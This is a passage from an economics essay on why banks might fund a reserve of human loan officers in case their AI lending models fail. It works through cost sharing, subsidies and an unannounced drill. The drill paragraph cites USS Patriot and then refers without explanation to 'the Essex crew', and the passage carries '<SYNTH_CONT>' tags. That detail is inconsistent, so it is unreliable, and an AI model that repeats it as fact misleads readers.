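Suppose each of the ten banks would bear 5% of the $10 billion loss, and borrowers and the public would bear the other half. A bank that keeps its officers spends $8 million a year and provides a third of the reserve. That third saves $10 million on average, but only $0.5 million of the saving goes to the bank. Like the players in a volunteer's dilemma, the bank would rather another bank provided the reserve, but here it wouldn't pay for the reserve even if it knew that nobody else would.

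The bank might also profit from the failure, since it would be open while its rivals were closed. If that earned it an extra $200 million, a 2% chance of the failure each year would be worth $4 million a year, or half the cost of its officers. A government that capped interest rates during the crisis would reduce this incentive.

Even an agreement among all ten banks wouldn't fund the reserve, because together they would save $15 million a year and pay $24 million. The public would also save $15 million, so taxpayers could contribute $10 million and still gain $5 million. The banks would then pay $14 million, which is $1 million less than they would save.

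To arrange this, governments could require large banks to keep loan officers, as Sweden requires them to provide cash services, or tax the banks that delegate and pay the ones that don't. Some electricity markets pay power stations for being available, even when their power isn't needed. A similar contract for loan officers should depend on regular tests, or banks would be paid whether or not their officers could still assess loans. The contract might also encourage other banks to dismiss their last officers sooner, which would make a failure more damaging.

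### A drill for loan officers

A regulator could test the reserve without stopping anyone's loan. On the minesweeper USS Patriot, the bridge team navigated by the stars while a second team tracked the ship by GPS, according to DVIDS's *Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)*. Similarly, banks could use their models for the real decisions for a month while people worked on copies of the applications without AI. The Essex crew did well after months of preparation, but a real failure might allow none, so the regulator would give no notice. It would also add some applications with serious errors.

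The delegating banks would first use whatever staff they had left, and the restraining banks would then take as many of the remaining applications as they could. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 applications, the delegating banks' staff decided 200 competently and on time, and the reserve decided another 150. If all the loans mattered equally and could not be made any other way, r would be 15%, as in the insurance example. If the reserve decided only 50 more, r would be 5%, and the reserve would save $10 million a year at a cost of $24 million. The regulator should repeat the drill every year with current applications, and ask the officers to train a few newcomers each time, to find out how quickly the reserve could grow.
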